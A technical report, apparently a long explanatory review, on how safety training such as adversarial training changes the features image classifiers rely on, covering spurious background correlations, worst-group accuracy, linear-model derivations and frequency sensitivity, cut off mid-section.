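# How Safety Training Changes the Features a Model Relies On

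## Features, reliance and the four kinds of safety training

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its rule for turning inputs into answers from examples, instead of getting it from a programmer. Developers sometimes change the training to deal with one particular danger, which this report calls safety training. An attacker might fool the model, or the model might leak personal data, retain knowledge that someone wants deleted, or help a user do harm. Safety training often does much of what its designers want, but it can also unintentionally change which properties of the input the model uses to reach its answers. The model may still score as well as before on an ordinary test, and make more errors only on data in which those properties no longer point to the right answer.

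### Two features in one picture

The Waterbirds dataset shows the problem in a simple form. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model has to decide whether the bird is a water bird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a land bird. In the training pictures, 95% of the water birds appear on water and 95% of the land birds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a water bird on land.

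A feature is a property of the input, or a pattern in a model's internal activity, that can carry information about the right answer. The bird is a core feature because it determines the right answer. The background is a spurious feature because it is correlated with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. For instance, a mallard in a bamboo forest is still a water bird. A shortcut is a rule a model has learned that uses a spurious feature. For example, the rule "if the background is water, the bird is a water bird" gives the right answer for 95% of the training pictures without using any information about the bird.

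Waterbirds is artificial, but shortcuts also occur in data that wasn't built to contain them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. The move to new hospitals was a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on.

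Even when the bird alone is enough to determine the label, a model may have a reason to use the background, because in some datasets the spurious feature adds information. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps on evidence that the photographs did not contain, so the most accurate predictor on those photographs has to use the ink. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds information to the core feature during training but not in use.

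Waterbirds, by contrast, fits the definition in Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, under which the spurious features give no further information about the label once the core features are known, even in the training data. A model that recognised the birds perfectly would gain nothing from using the water. If a model relies on the water anyway, the cause must be how it learns.

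Part of that cause is that networks tend to learn simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images with a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph of a car or truck in the other. Either half was enough to predict the label, but neural networks trained in the standard way, by stochastic gradient descent (many small corrections, each computed from a few examples), used only the digit. On some of their synthetic data, the networks relied on the simplest feature even when it predicted the label less well than the complex ones. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) considers a two-layer network where the true signal is a combination of two inputs and the spurious feature is linear. It proves that the spurious feature inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as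 strong as it can be. A stretch of blue is presumably easier to learn than the outline of a guillemot, but it is less clear how far these results carry over to large networks and natural photographs.

### The same average from different features

Suppose we test two models on a set of pictures, half land birds and half water birds, with the same 95% correlation as the training pictures. The accuracies below are invented.

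| Group | Share of test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | 47.5% | 99% | 97% |
| Water bird on water | 47.5% | 99% | 95% |
| Land bird on water | 2.5% | 44% | 97% |
| Water bird on land | 2.5% | 34% | 95% |
| Average over the whole test | 100% | 96% | 96% |

The two models have the same average accuracy, but Model A relies heavily on the background and Model B does not use it. Worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, is 34% for Model A and 95% for Model B. All of the difference comes from pictures that break the usual pairing of bird and background, which are one in twenty and so count for only a twentieth of the average. On a test with the four groups in equal numbers, Model A would drop to 69% and Model B would stay at 96%.

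If two features appear together in every picture, testing on more pictures of the same sort can't show which one a model relies on. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task of telling stars from moons, where the stars always sit in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. A network can succeed by using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. When the shapes were moved around, a standard network fell to guessing, which showed that it had relied on position.

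Feature reliance is how much a model's output changes when a feature is altered and the rest is held fixed. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines a related measure based on errors. It is the model's loss on data where one variable has been scrambled, so that it carries no information about the answer, divided by the model's loss on the intact data. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. If the loss is the share of wrong answers, Model A's loss is 4% on the intact test and 31% when backgrounds are assigned to the birds at random, half land and half water, so its reliance on the background is 7.75. Model B's loss is 4% in both cases, so its reliance is 1.

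Real training runs produce pairs much like this one. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and got 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% on the worst group. (Their test set has equal numbers of each bird on both backgrounds, so they weighted the average to match the training proportions.) They then penalised large network weights more strongly and compared two training goals. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, gave 95.7% on average and 21.3% on the worst group. Training that minimised the loss of the worst group gave 96.6% and 84.6%. The two models differ by less than one point in average accuracy, the score most developers would look at first, but by 63 points on the worst group.

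Such differences can arise even when the training goal stays the same. D'Amour and colleagues kept the data and the method fixed and changed only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records, they found models that scored equally well on ordinary tests but behaved differently on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. This matters for any claim about safety training, because two models trained the same way may already rely on different features.

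Worst-group accuracy also has weaknesses. It is only as reliable as the division into groups, and a low figure can come from too few examples or a few difficult species as well as from reliance on the background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a Waterbirds minority group while keeping the groups the same, and most of the methods it compared lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is a good indicator of reliance on the background in Waterbirds, but it does not measure that reliance directly.

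### Present, readable and used

A feature can be present in the input without leaving much trace in the model. It can also be readable, meaning that someone can decode it from the model's internal activity, usually with a probe (a small classifier trained on that activity). The model uses a feature if changing the feature would change the model's output, and a feature can be present or readable without being used.

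A network can contain a readable feature and still rely more on another. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on their own version of Waterbirds, with the usual 95% correlation between bird type and background. Its accuracy on the worst group was 73.8%, but rose to 93.7% when the same kinds of birds were shown on plain grey. For a network trained with a 100% correlation, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks could recognise birds about as well as one trained on balanced data, but when a background was present, it outweighed the bird. The networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, which may account for some of their ability to recognise birds, though Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results on other data without pretraining.

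They also returned to the two-part images of Shah and colleagues. When the simple half predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks got 0% on the worst group. A probe could still recover the other half with high accuracy when it showed a second digit or an item of clothing, but was much less accurate with cars and trucks, where the difference in difficulty was greatest. So a network whose answers don't reflect a feature may have kept or lost it, and the remedy depends on which. If the feature is still readable, retraining the final layer can be enough.

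Probes can also mislead in the other direction, by finding information the model doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that language models encode properties that are random noise with respect to their task. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. Removing internal features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

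A probe can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found places in the middle layers where swapping in activity from another image flipped the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count there. A rise or fall in probe accuracy after safety training is therefore weak evidence that the model's reliance on a feature has changed. Testing for a change in reliance requires altering the feature and observing the effect on the output.

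### What the four kinds of training do

Adversarial training defends against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make the model err. During training, developers repeatedly generate such inputs, keeping the alterations within a limit called the attack budget, and train the model to label them correctly. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, count adversarial training among the three main classes of defence that have proved resilient.

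Private training limits what anyone can learn about a single person's record from the finished model. Its most common form, DP-SGD, changes the correction step by clipping each example's gradient (the correction computed from that example alone) to a maximum size and adding random noise. The privacy budget limits how much one person's data can affect the result, and a smaller budget is stricter.

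Unlearning aims to make a trained model act as if certain material had never been in its training data, either because a person has withdrawn their data or because the developers decide that the model should not have certain knowledge. Retraining from scratch without the material achieves this but takes a lot of compute, so most methods adjust the existing model, and researchers judge the result against a retrained one.

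Preference fine-tuning further trains a language model on judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization trains on the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Developers use preference fine-tuning to make models more helpful and to reduce harmful output, for instance by favouring refusals of dangerous requests.

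### Hidden shifts and intended ones

Each of these methods has a natural test of success. Developers can attack the adversarially trained model, calculate the privacy budget, compare the unlearned model with its retrained reference, and ask raters whether they like the new answers better. None of these tests checks whether a model still recognizes a mallard when the background changes from a lake to a forest. A shift in reliance counts as hidden when the intervention passes its own test and that test does not reveal the shift. For example, Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained image classifiers relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did, which a score for accuracy under attack would not reveal. Developers could often detect a hidden shift with a table of results for four groups, one for each pairing of two kinds of object with two kinds of background, if they thought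 to make one and had images for every group.

A change in the features a model relies on need not be harmful. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of their networks on a small set of pictures in which bird and background were no longer correlated, so that the networks would rely more on the bird. Unlearning should end a model's reliance on whatever it learned from the deleted material, and training a model to refuse dangerous requests should make it more sensitive to signs of danger. The worry is that training also changes the model's reliance on features it was not meant to affect.

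Even greater reliance on a spurious feature can be harmless for a time. Model A makes fewer mistakes than Model B when fewer than 5% of the pictures break the usual pairing, and more when the share is higher. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give a natural example. The tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon, so one could predict the tide fairly well from the light even though neither causes the other. In their survey of the research literature, very few papers defined "spurious" by causation. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, would not hold on new data, was not one a human would use, or was socially or ethically harmful. These grounds can conflict. Birdwatchers, for example, take habitat into account, and the background is decent evidence on a coast where the gulls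 stay by the sea. To show that a shift in reliance did harm, one has to name the data on which the model now does worse or give another reason it should not use the feature.

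## Adversarial training and reliance on image backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues presented two kinds of evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds: a derivation in a linear model and tests of networks trained on ImageNet. The effect depends considerably on the kind of alteration the training defends against, and the evidence is much stronger for some kinds than for others.

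### Training on the worst case

Where ordinary training minimises the average loss (a number that measures how wrong an answer is), adversarial training minimises the average of the largest loss that an attacker could cause. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, give the usual form of this min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

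Here x is the image, y is its correct label, f is the model with parameters θ, L is the loss, and δ is the alteration to the image. The attack budget ε limits the size of δ. The attacker solves the inner problem by choosing the δ that maximizes the loss on each image, and the developer solves the outer problem by choosing the θ that minimizes the resulting loss.

The size of an alteration can be measured in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 4/255 can change every colour value by up to 4 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, regardless of how much it changes the others. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. A budget under either of these two norms limits the combined change across the image, so a larger change to the bird leaves less room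 to change the water.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers usually approximate the solution by projected gradient descent. They compute which small change to the image would raise the loss fastest, take a step in that direction, bring the result back within the budget if it has exceeded it, and repeat. For the networks that Moayeri and colleagues tested, training altered each batch of images with three such steps, then updated the parameters as usual on the altered images.

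### How an attack becomes a penalty on the weights

For a linear model, the inner problem has an exact solution. Moayeri and colleagues considered a regression in which the prediction ⟨X, θ⟩ is the sum of the features X weighted by θ. The true value Y depends only on the core features, plus noise, so ordinary training with unlimited data gives the spurious features zero weight.

Suppose the attacker adds δ to the features. The error changes from Y − ⟨X, θ⟩ to Y − ⟨X, θ⟩ − ⟨δ, θ⟩, so the most that the attacker can do is to make ⟨δ, θ⟩ as large as the budget allows and give it the sign that adds to the existing error. Hölder's inequality sets the limit: ⟨δ, θ⟩ is at most the norm of δ times the dual norm of θ. If the attack uses the ℓp norm, the dual norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attacker can always reach this limit, which gives

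worst-case error = |Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε × (dual norm of θ)

An ℓ∞ attacker moves every feature by ε in whichever direction hurts the prediction, so the total effect is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm. An ℓ1 attacker does best by putting the whole change into the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the effect is ε times the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ2 attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight, and the effect is ε times the ℓ2 norm, which is its own dual.

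Training minimises the average of the squared error. If the features and the noise follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, the average works out as

σ² + 2cεσ‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖²

where σ is the root-mean-square size of the ordinary error, c is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and ‖θ‖ is the dual norm. *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (2020) has the same expression for the ℓ∞ attack. So adversarial training of a linear model amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights, and a larger budget makes the penalty heavier. Whether it increases reliance on spurious features depends on whether using them makes the dual norm smaller.

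### A core feature and its near-copy

In an example with invented numbers, a core feature equals the right answer exactly, and a spurious feature equals the right answer plus an error. The right answer has a standard deviation of 1, the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attack budget is 0.5. One model puts a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious feature, while another puts a weight of one half on each.

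| Attack | Penalised norm, core only | Penalised norm, even split | Worst-case error, core only | Worst-case error, even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The table reports mean absolute errors. Splitting the weight between the two features adds 0.04 to the ordinary error, because the model now takes in half of the copying error. Under an ℓ2 or ℓ1 attack, this increase is small compared with the protection the split provides. If the model uses only the core feature, the attacker can apply the whole perturbation to it, but if the model uses both, the attacker must divide the perturbation between them or leave one unchanged. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the attacker can move both features by the full 0.5 at once, so splitting the weight gives no protection and using the core feature alone is better.

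This changes if the copy is on a larger scale. Suppose its values are three times as large as before, so that a weight of one third gives the same prediction. Under the ℓ∞ attack, a model that uses only the copy then has a penalised norm of one third. Its worst-case error is about 0.25, half that of the core-only model, because an alteration of 0.5 makes less difference to a feature that is three times larger. In a photograph, the equivalent would be a background that takes larger pixel changes to disguise than the bird does.

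On data like the training data, the differences between these models would be easy to miss. The even split has an ordinary error of 0.04, and the model that relies only on the enlarged copy has an error of 0.08. But suppose the copy varies independently of the core feature, with the same spread as before. The core-only model still makes no errors, while the average error rises to 0.57 for the even split and 1.13 for the copy-only model. The copy-only model then does worse than always predicting the mean, which would give an average error of 0.80.

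Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern when they solved the training problem numerically for five features, two of them core. They measured reliance as the share of the squared weights that falls on spurious features. This share rose with the attack budget under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. With an ℓ1 attack and a large budget, the model weighted all the features about equally, so the share roughly matched the fraction of features that were spurious. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the models ignored the spurious features until the researchers scaled those features up. The researchers then broke the correlations by adding random noise to them. This shift consistently harmed models that could use all the features more than models restricted to the core ones, although either kind could have the lower loss on unshifted data.

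The derivation is exact, but its assumptions are strong. It treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input, which fairly describes a bird and the lake behind it but not a colour cast over the whole picture. It also assumes unlimited training data and a model that computes a weighted sum of pixels. Deep networks are more complex than that, so experiments are needed to determine whether image classifiers behave this way.

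### Twenty ImageNet classifiers

Moayeri and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and a smaller version of it, ResNet-18. For each size, they took five models trained against ℓ2 attacks, with budgets from 0.25 to 5, and five trained against ℓ∞ attacks, with budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They compared these twenty adversarially trained models with an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary ResNet-50. All the models had learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

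The most direct test used ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes. Other researchers had cut out the objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds, taken either from another picture of the same class or from a picture chosen at random. The background gap is a model's accuracy on the same-class version minus its accuracy on the random version. Both versions involve pasting, so the gap excludes most of the accuracy lost to the pasting itself. For the ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 5, the gap was 18.9% of its accuracy on the same-class version, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

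On Waterbirds, the researchers kept each network fixed and trained only a new final layer to tell water birds from land birds. The gap here is the difference in accuracy between pictures with the usual pairing of bird and background and pictures with the reverse pairing. This test is slightly different because the new layer learned from data with a 95% correlation between bird type and background. A large gap shows that the network's internal features made the background easy to use, but the original classifier may not have used it much.

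The remaining two tests in the table below measured reliance by adding noise to one part of a picture at a time. If noise on the object lowers accuracy much more than noise on the background, the model relies mostly on the object. RIVAL10 has ten broad classes and outlines of the objects, and the models again needed a new final layer. Salient ImageNet-1M marks the core regions of ImageNet pictures, and the original 1,000-class models can be tested on it unchanged.

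| Test | Trained against ℓ2 attacks | Trained against ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9: background gap larger than the ordinary model's | 9 of 10 models | 5 of 10 models |
| Waterbirds: gap larger than the ordinary model's | 10 of 10 models | 6 of 10 models |
| RIVAL10: relative sensitivity to the object | Falls | Falls |
| Salient ImageNet-1M: relative sensitivity to the core region | Falls | No consistent fall |

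The ℓ2 results are strong because they agree across four datasets and two kinds of measurement, and the gaps on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds grow almost steadily with the budget. The ℓ∞ results are much weaker. Five models out of ten is what we would expect if the training had no effect on the background gap, and six out of ten is hardly better. Each model size also had only one ordinary model for comparison. Changing the random seed alone can change which features a network relies on, so small differences from that baseline are weak evidence that the training had an effect.

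Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the scale of the spurious features explains the exception on Salient ImageNet-1M. With ten very different classes, turning one typical background into another takes a large alteration. With 1,000 classes, many of them similar, some wrong class probably has a background close to the one in the picture, so a small alteration is enough and the background gives less protection. This fits the linear model, in which ℓ∞ training favours a spurious feature only when its scale is large. The explanation is plausible but remains a conjecture, because they didn't measure the scale of the backgrounds and the two datasets also differ in whether the network had a new final layer.

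Repeat tests covered a wider ResNet-50 and five other architectures. The wide network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 had a background gap 50% larger than the same network with ordinary training, and the ℓ2 models of the other five architectures also relied more on spurious features. But some of the wide ℓ∞ models seemed to rely on them less than the ordinary model did, which the linear analysis does not explain.

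### Lower accuracy as a rival explanation

Adversarial training makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. The ordinary ResNet-50 gets 75.8% on ImageNet, while the versions trained with the largest budgets get 56.1% (ℓ2) and 54.5% (ℓ∞). This drop in accuracy could by itself widen the background gap. *Corner Cases* (2025) notes in its review of the ImageNet-9 research that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds, so perhaps any change that lowered a network's accuracy by twenty points would make it rely on them more.

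To test whether adversarially trained models rely more on backgrounds or are simply worse at recognising things, Moayeri and colleagues compared two kinds of distribution shift. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage to ImageNet pictures, which affects the object and the background alike but keeps them together. For ObjectNet, people photographed household objects at home in unusual places and positions, and 113 of its classes are also in ImageNet. If adversarially trained models were simply worse at recognising things, the ratio of their accuracy on each dataset to their accuracy on ImageNet should be about the same as for other models. The ratio was about the same for all the models on ImageNet-C, but on ObjectNet it was lower for the adversarially trained ones.

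That is good evidence that lower accuracy is only part of the explanation, but it is less clear that the background explains the rest. ObjectNet also changes the objects' rotation and the camera angle, so an adversarially trained network might just be worse at recognising a chair from above.

Research on other models shows how much this can matter. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to descriptions in words, on a set of animal photographs that its designers had split into easy and hard backgrounds. CLIP got 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set wrong, which looks like reliance on the background. But when Agarwal and colleagues worked out which regions of each picture had driven the answer, the proportion they put down to the background was nearly the same in the two sets, 6.23% and 7.26%. Most of the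 errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. (Their method of finding the regions has its own errors, of course.)

ImageNet-9 avoids this difficulty because the objects are the same in both versions and only the source of the background differs. Differences in accuracy between models can still affect the gap, although dividing it by accuracy on the same-class version helps. A better control would compare similarly accurate models, such as the ordinary ResNet-18 (69.8% on ImageNet) and the ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1 (70.4%). That comparison would still mix the effect of adversarial training with the effect of network size.

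*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) found a similar conflict but did not tie it to backgrounds. It tested 55 ImageNet models and found that, within a given architecture, models that were more robust to attack were less robust to natural shifts.

### When a spurious feature helps against attack

If the linear analysis is right, a spurious feature should make a model harder to attack as long as the feature stays correlated with the label. Moayeri and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They made most pictures from five of the classes redder and most from the other five greener, by adding 0.25 to the red or green channel on a scale from 0 to 1. In the strongest version, 19 pictures had their class's usual tint for every one that had the opposite tint. They trained ResNet-18s with standard training and attacked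 them on test pictures with the same mixture of tints.

A stronger correlation gave higher accuracy on unaltered pictures, because the tint narrows ten classes down to five. It also gave higher accuracy under attack, and this gain was up to four times as large, probably because the attacker's changes are too small to remove the tint. A common attack budget for CIFAR-10 lets the attacker change each value by 8/255, or about 0.03, while the tint is 0.25. Changing the brightness instead of the colour gave the same result, as did real backgrounds in nearly all cases. When networks were fine-tuned and tested on ImageNet-9 pictures, using same-class backgrounds instead of random ones raised accuracy more under attack than on unaltered pictures.

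Earlier researchers often blamed adversarial examples on spurious correlations, arguing that attackers exploit subtle patterns with no real connection to the label. This view is compatible with the CIFAR-10 result if the patterns differ. Attackers can reverse a faint pattern with a tiny alteration, whereas a broad red or green tint helps protect the network. However, the CIFAR-10 networks had ordinary training, so the experiment shows that a large spurious feature is useful against attacks, not that adversarial training would make a network rely on it more.

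### Small budgets and overlapping classes

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found exceptions to the conflict at small budgets. In their model, each example belongs to one of two classes and has a core feature and a spurious feature. Each feature's values form two overlapping Gaussian clusters, which are easier to distinguish the further apart they are. The core feature's value always comes from the cluster that matches the example's class, while the spurious feature's value does so with a probability that sets how strongly the feature correlates with the class.

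Because full adversarial training is hard to analyse, they replaced it with two stages. They fitted a linear classifier to the clean data, shifted every training example by the attack budget in the direction that hurt this classifier most, and fitted a second classifier to the shifted data. They then compared the two classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious feature matched the class only half the time. The attack budget was 0.01, while the features had a standard deviation of 1 and cluster centres between 0.5 and 3 from zero.

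When the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core feature and the correlation was strong, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks could lower accuracy on the shifted test, in line with the earlier result. But ℓ∞ attacks could raise accuracy when the correlation was moderate, for a wide range of separabilities, or when the correlation was strong and the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. ℓ2 attacks gave no reliable gains. Experiments on artificial data showed much the same pattern, including when the data were altered afresh at every training step, as in real adversarial training.

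Simple arithmetic suggests why. An ℓ∞ attack moves every feature by the same amount, 0.01. Suppose both features have cluster centres at 0.5 and the spurious feature matches the class 60% of the time. The mismatched examples cancel most of the matched ones, so the spurious feature's average value for the class is 0.1. The attack removes a tenth of that, but only a fiftieth of the core feature's average of 0.5, which should make the second classifier rely relatively more on the core feature. If the spurious feature instead matches the class 95% of the time and its clusters are centred at 3, its average is 2.7. The attack barely changes that, so the second classifier should rely relatively more on the spurious feature. An ℓ2 attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight, so it mostly damages whichever feature the first classifier relied on more.

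I think these results extend the earlier analysis more than they contradict it. Moayeri and colleagues assumed that the spurious features add no information beyond the core ones, so an ordinary linear model starts with no reliance on them and adversarial training can only increase it. In the model of Wang and colleagues, the core clusters overlap and the spurious feature helps classify ambiguous examples. An ordinary classifier therefore already uses it, and adversarial training can decrease that reliance as well as increase it. This might explain the wide ResNets that seemed to rely less on backgrounds after ℓ∞ training.

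But the evidence comes entirely from artificial data with two features, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real images. It is also unclear how much we can infer from a shift of one hundredth of a standard deviation about the budgets developers use. In the ResNet experiments, the mildest ℓ2 training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by less than two points, and the background gaps grew with the budget. The effect of very small budgets is therefore probably minor in either direction.

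### Newer training methods and vision-language models

Some newer forms of adversarial training may increase reliance on the background further. In inverse adversarial training, developers alter a picture to make the model more confident of the right label, then train the model to give similar answers when the picture is attacked. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024) used heat maps of the regions that contributed most to the answer to compare a model trained this way with one that had standard adversarial training. As they strengthened the confidence-raising alterations, the inversely trained model's heat maps overlapped more with the background, with no matching increase for the object. A plausible reason is that anything that often appears with the labelled object can raise confidence, such as grass behind a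 sheep. This evidence is rather indirect, because Zhang and colleagues defined foreground and background by how strongly a region activated the class, and because a heat map does not show what would happen if the background changed.

They then tried to remove the effect. Their method computes the model's output from the background alone, subtracts it from the confident answer used as the training target, and adds a loss term that separates the two. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 62.64% to 65.90% on unaltered pictures and from 40.18% to 41.70% under a strong combination of ℓ∞ attacks. So a model can apparently rely less on the background without becoming easier to attack, at least under ℓ∞ attacks, where, according to the theory, background features have an advantage only if their scale is large.

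Luo and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, argue in a later paper that removing the background's influence altogether would be a mistake. They took 50 pictures from each ImageNet class and blanked out everything but the object. Accuracy fell for many classes, but for others it barely fell or even rose. A single background gap averages over all classes, so it could hide differences between classes where an adversarially trained model relies on the background harmlessly and classes where the background misleads it.

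Adversarial training can clearly improve accuracy under other kinds of shift. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on five sets of small medical images and tested them on versions with noise, blur, changed contrast and similar damage. ℓ∞ adversarial training raised accuracy on the damaged images from 24.89% to 45.78% for tissue slides and from 27.72% to 60.90% for retinal scans. Chest X-rays for pneumonia were the one exception among the five sets. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on undamaged images, for example from 88.55% to 76.08% on the tissue slides. Like the corruptions in ImageNet-C, these don't separate a spurious feature from the label. A hospital could find that adversarial training makes its classifier more accurate on blurry scans and still not know whether the classifier relies on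 a metal token in the corner of the scan.

There is less evidence on vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of them, including six versions of CLIP with adversarial fine-tuning. The fine-tuned versions did about as well as plain CLIP on ImageNet but worse on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that ordinary networks get wrong (34.17% average accuracy), and on photographs of objects with misleading written labels stuck to them (31.6%).

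The heat maps that Jia and colleagues made do not really support reading this as the same side effect in a different form, although written labels are a kind of spurious feature. Plain CLIP responded most strongly to the text, and the adversarially fine-tuned versions still responded to it but had smoother maps. The fine-tuned models may simply recognise the objects less well. Results on ImageNet-A are no easier to interpret, since its pictures are hard for many reasons.

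A direct test would show plain and adversarially fine-tuned CLIP the same objects on different backgrounds. Agarwal and colleagues made 33,000 suitable images by editing objects from 33 ImageNet classes onto 20 kinds of background. Plain CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.78 points lower on these images than on the original photographs, with almost no drop for some classes and more than 50 points for others. Flaws in the editing may explain part of the drop, but they would affect both kinds of CLIP, so a larger drop after adversarial fine-tuning would be fairly good evidence that the effect extends beyond ResNets.

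## Adversarial training and the loss of fine image detail

Adversarial training also makes image classifiers rely less on fine detail, such as the barring on a feather, and more on broad shapes and shading. This is probably because small alterations can hardly change broad shapes and shading, just as they can hardly change backgrounds. Adversarially trained classifiers often classify noisy and blurred images better than ordinary classifiers do, but foggy and low-contrast images worse.

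### Splitting an image by frequency

Spatial frequency is how rapidly brightness or colour changes across an image. The Fourier transform expresses any image as a sum of waves, each with its own frequency, direction and strength. In a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the slowest wave goes from dark to light and back once across the whole width, and the fastest alternates from one pixel to the next. Low-frequency waves carry broad shapes and shading, and high-frequency waves carry texture and sharp edges.

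Filtering a picture means setting the strength of some of its waves to zero and adding up the rest. A low-pass filter keeps the slow waves, and would reduce a photo of a gull on water to a pale blur against grey. A high-pass filter keeps the fast waves, which leaves faint traces of feathers and ripples.

Most of the energy in natural photographs is in the low frequencies, but the high frequencies are informative too. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy was above 30% on low-pass pictures that looked like blobs of colour, and reached 50% on high-pass pictures in which people could see almost nothing. Fine detail is therefore useful to an ordinary classifier.

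### Fog, contrast and noise

In earlier results, adversarial training had made CIFAR-10 classifiers more accurate on noisy and many blurred pictures, but had cut accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. Yin and colleagues suspected that the effect depended on which frequencies a change altered. Noise and blur mostly affect higher frequencies (relative to what natural pictures contain), while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low ones.

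To test this, they added waves one at a time to CIFAR-10 test images, all of the same total size, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the very lowest. On images with random noise only in the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

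They also used CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to the test pictures at five levels of severity. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022) made a similar comparison in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, using a smaller network and 19 kinds of damage. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test pictures | Yin: ordinary | Yin: adversarial | Chan: ordinary | Chan: adversarial |
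|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3 | 87.3 | 93.1 | 79.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 86.2 | 56.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 41.2 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 50.2 | 73.3 |
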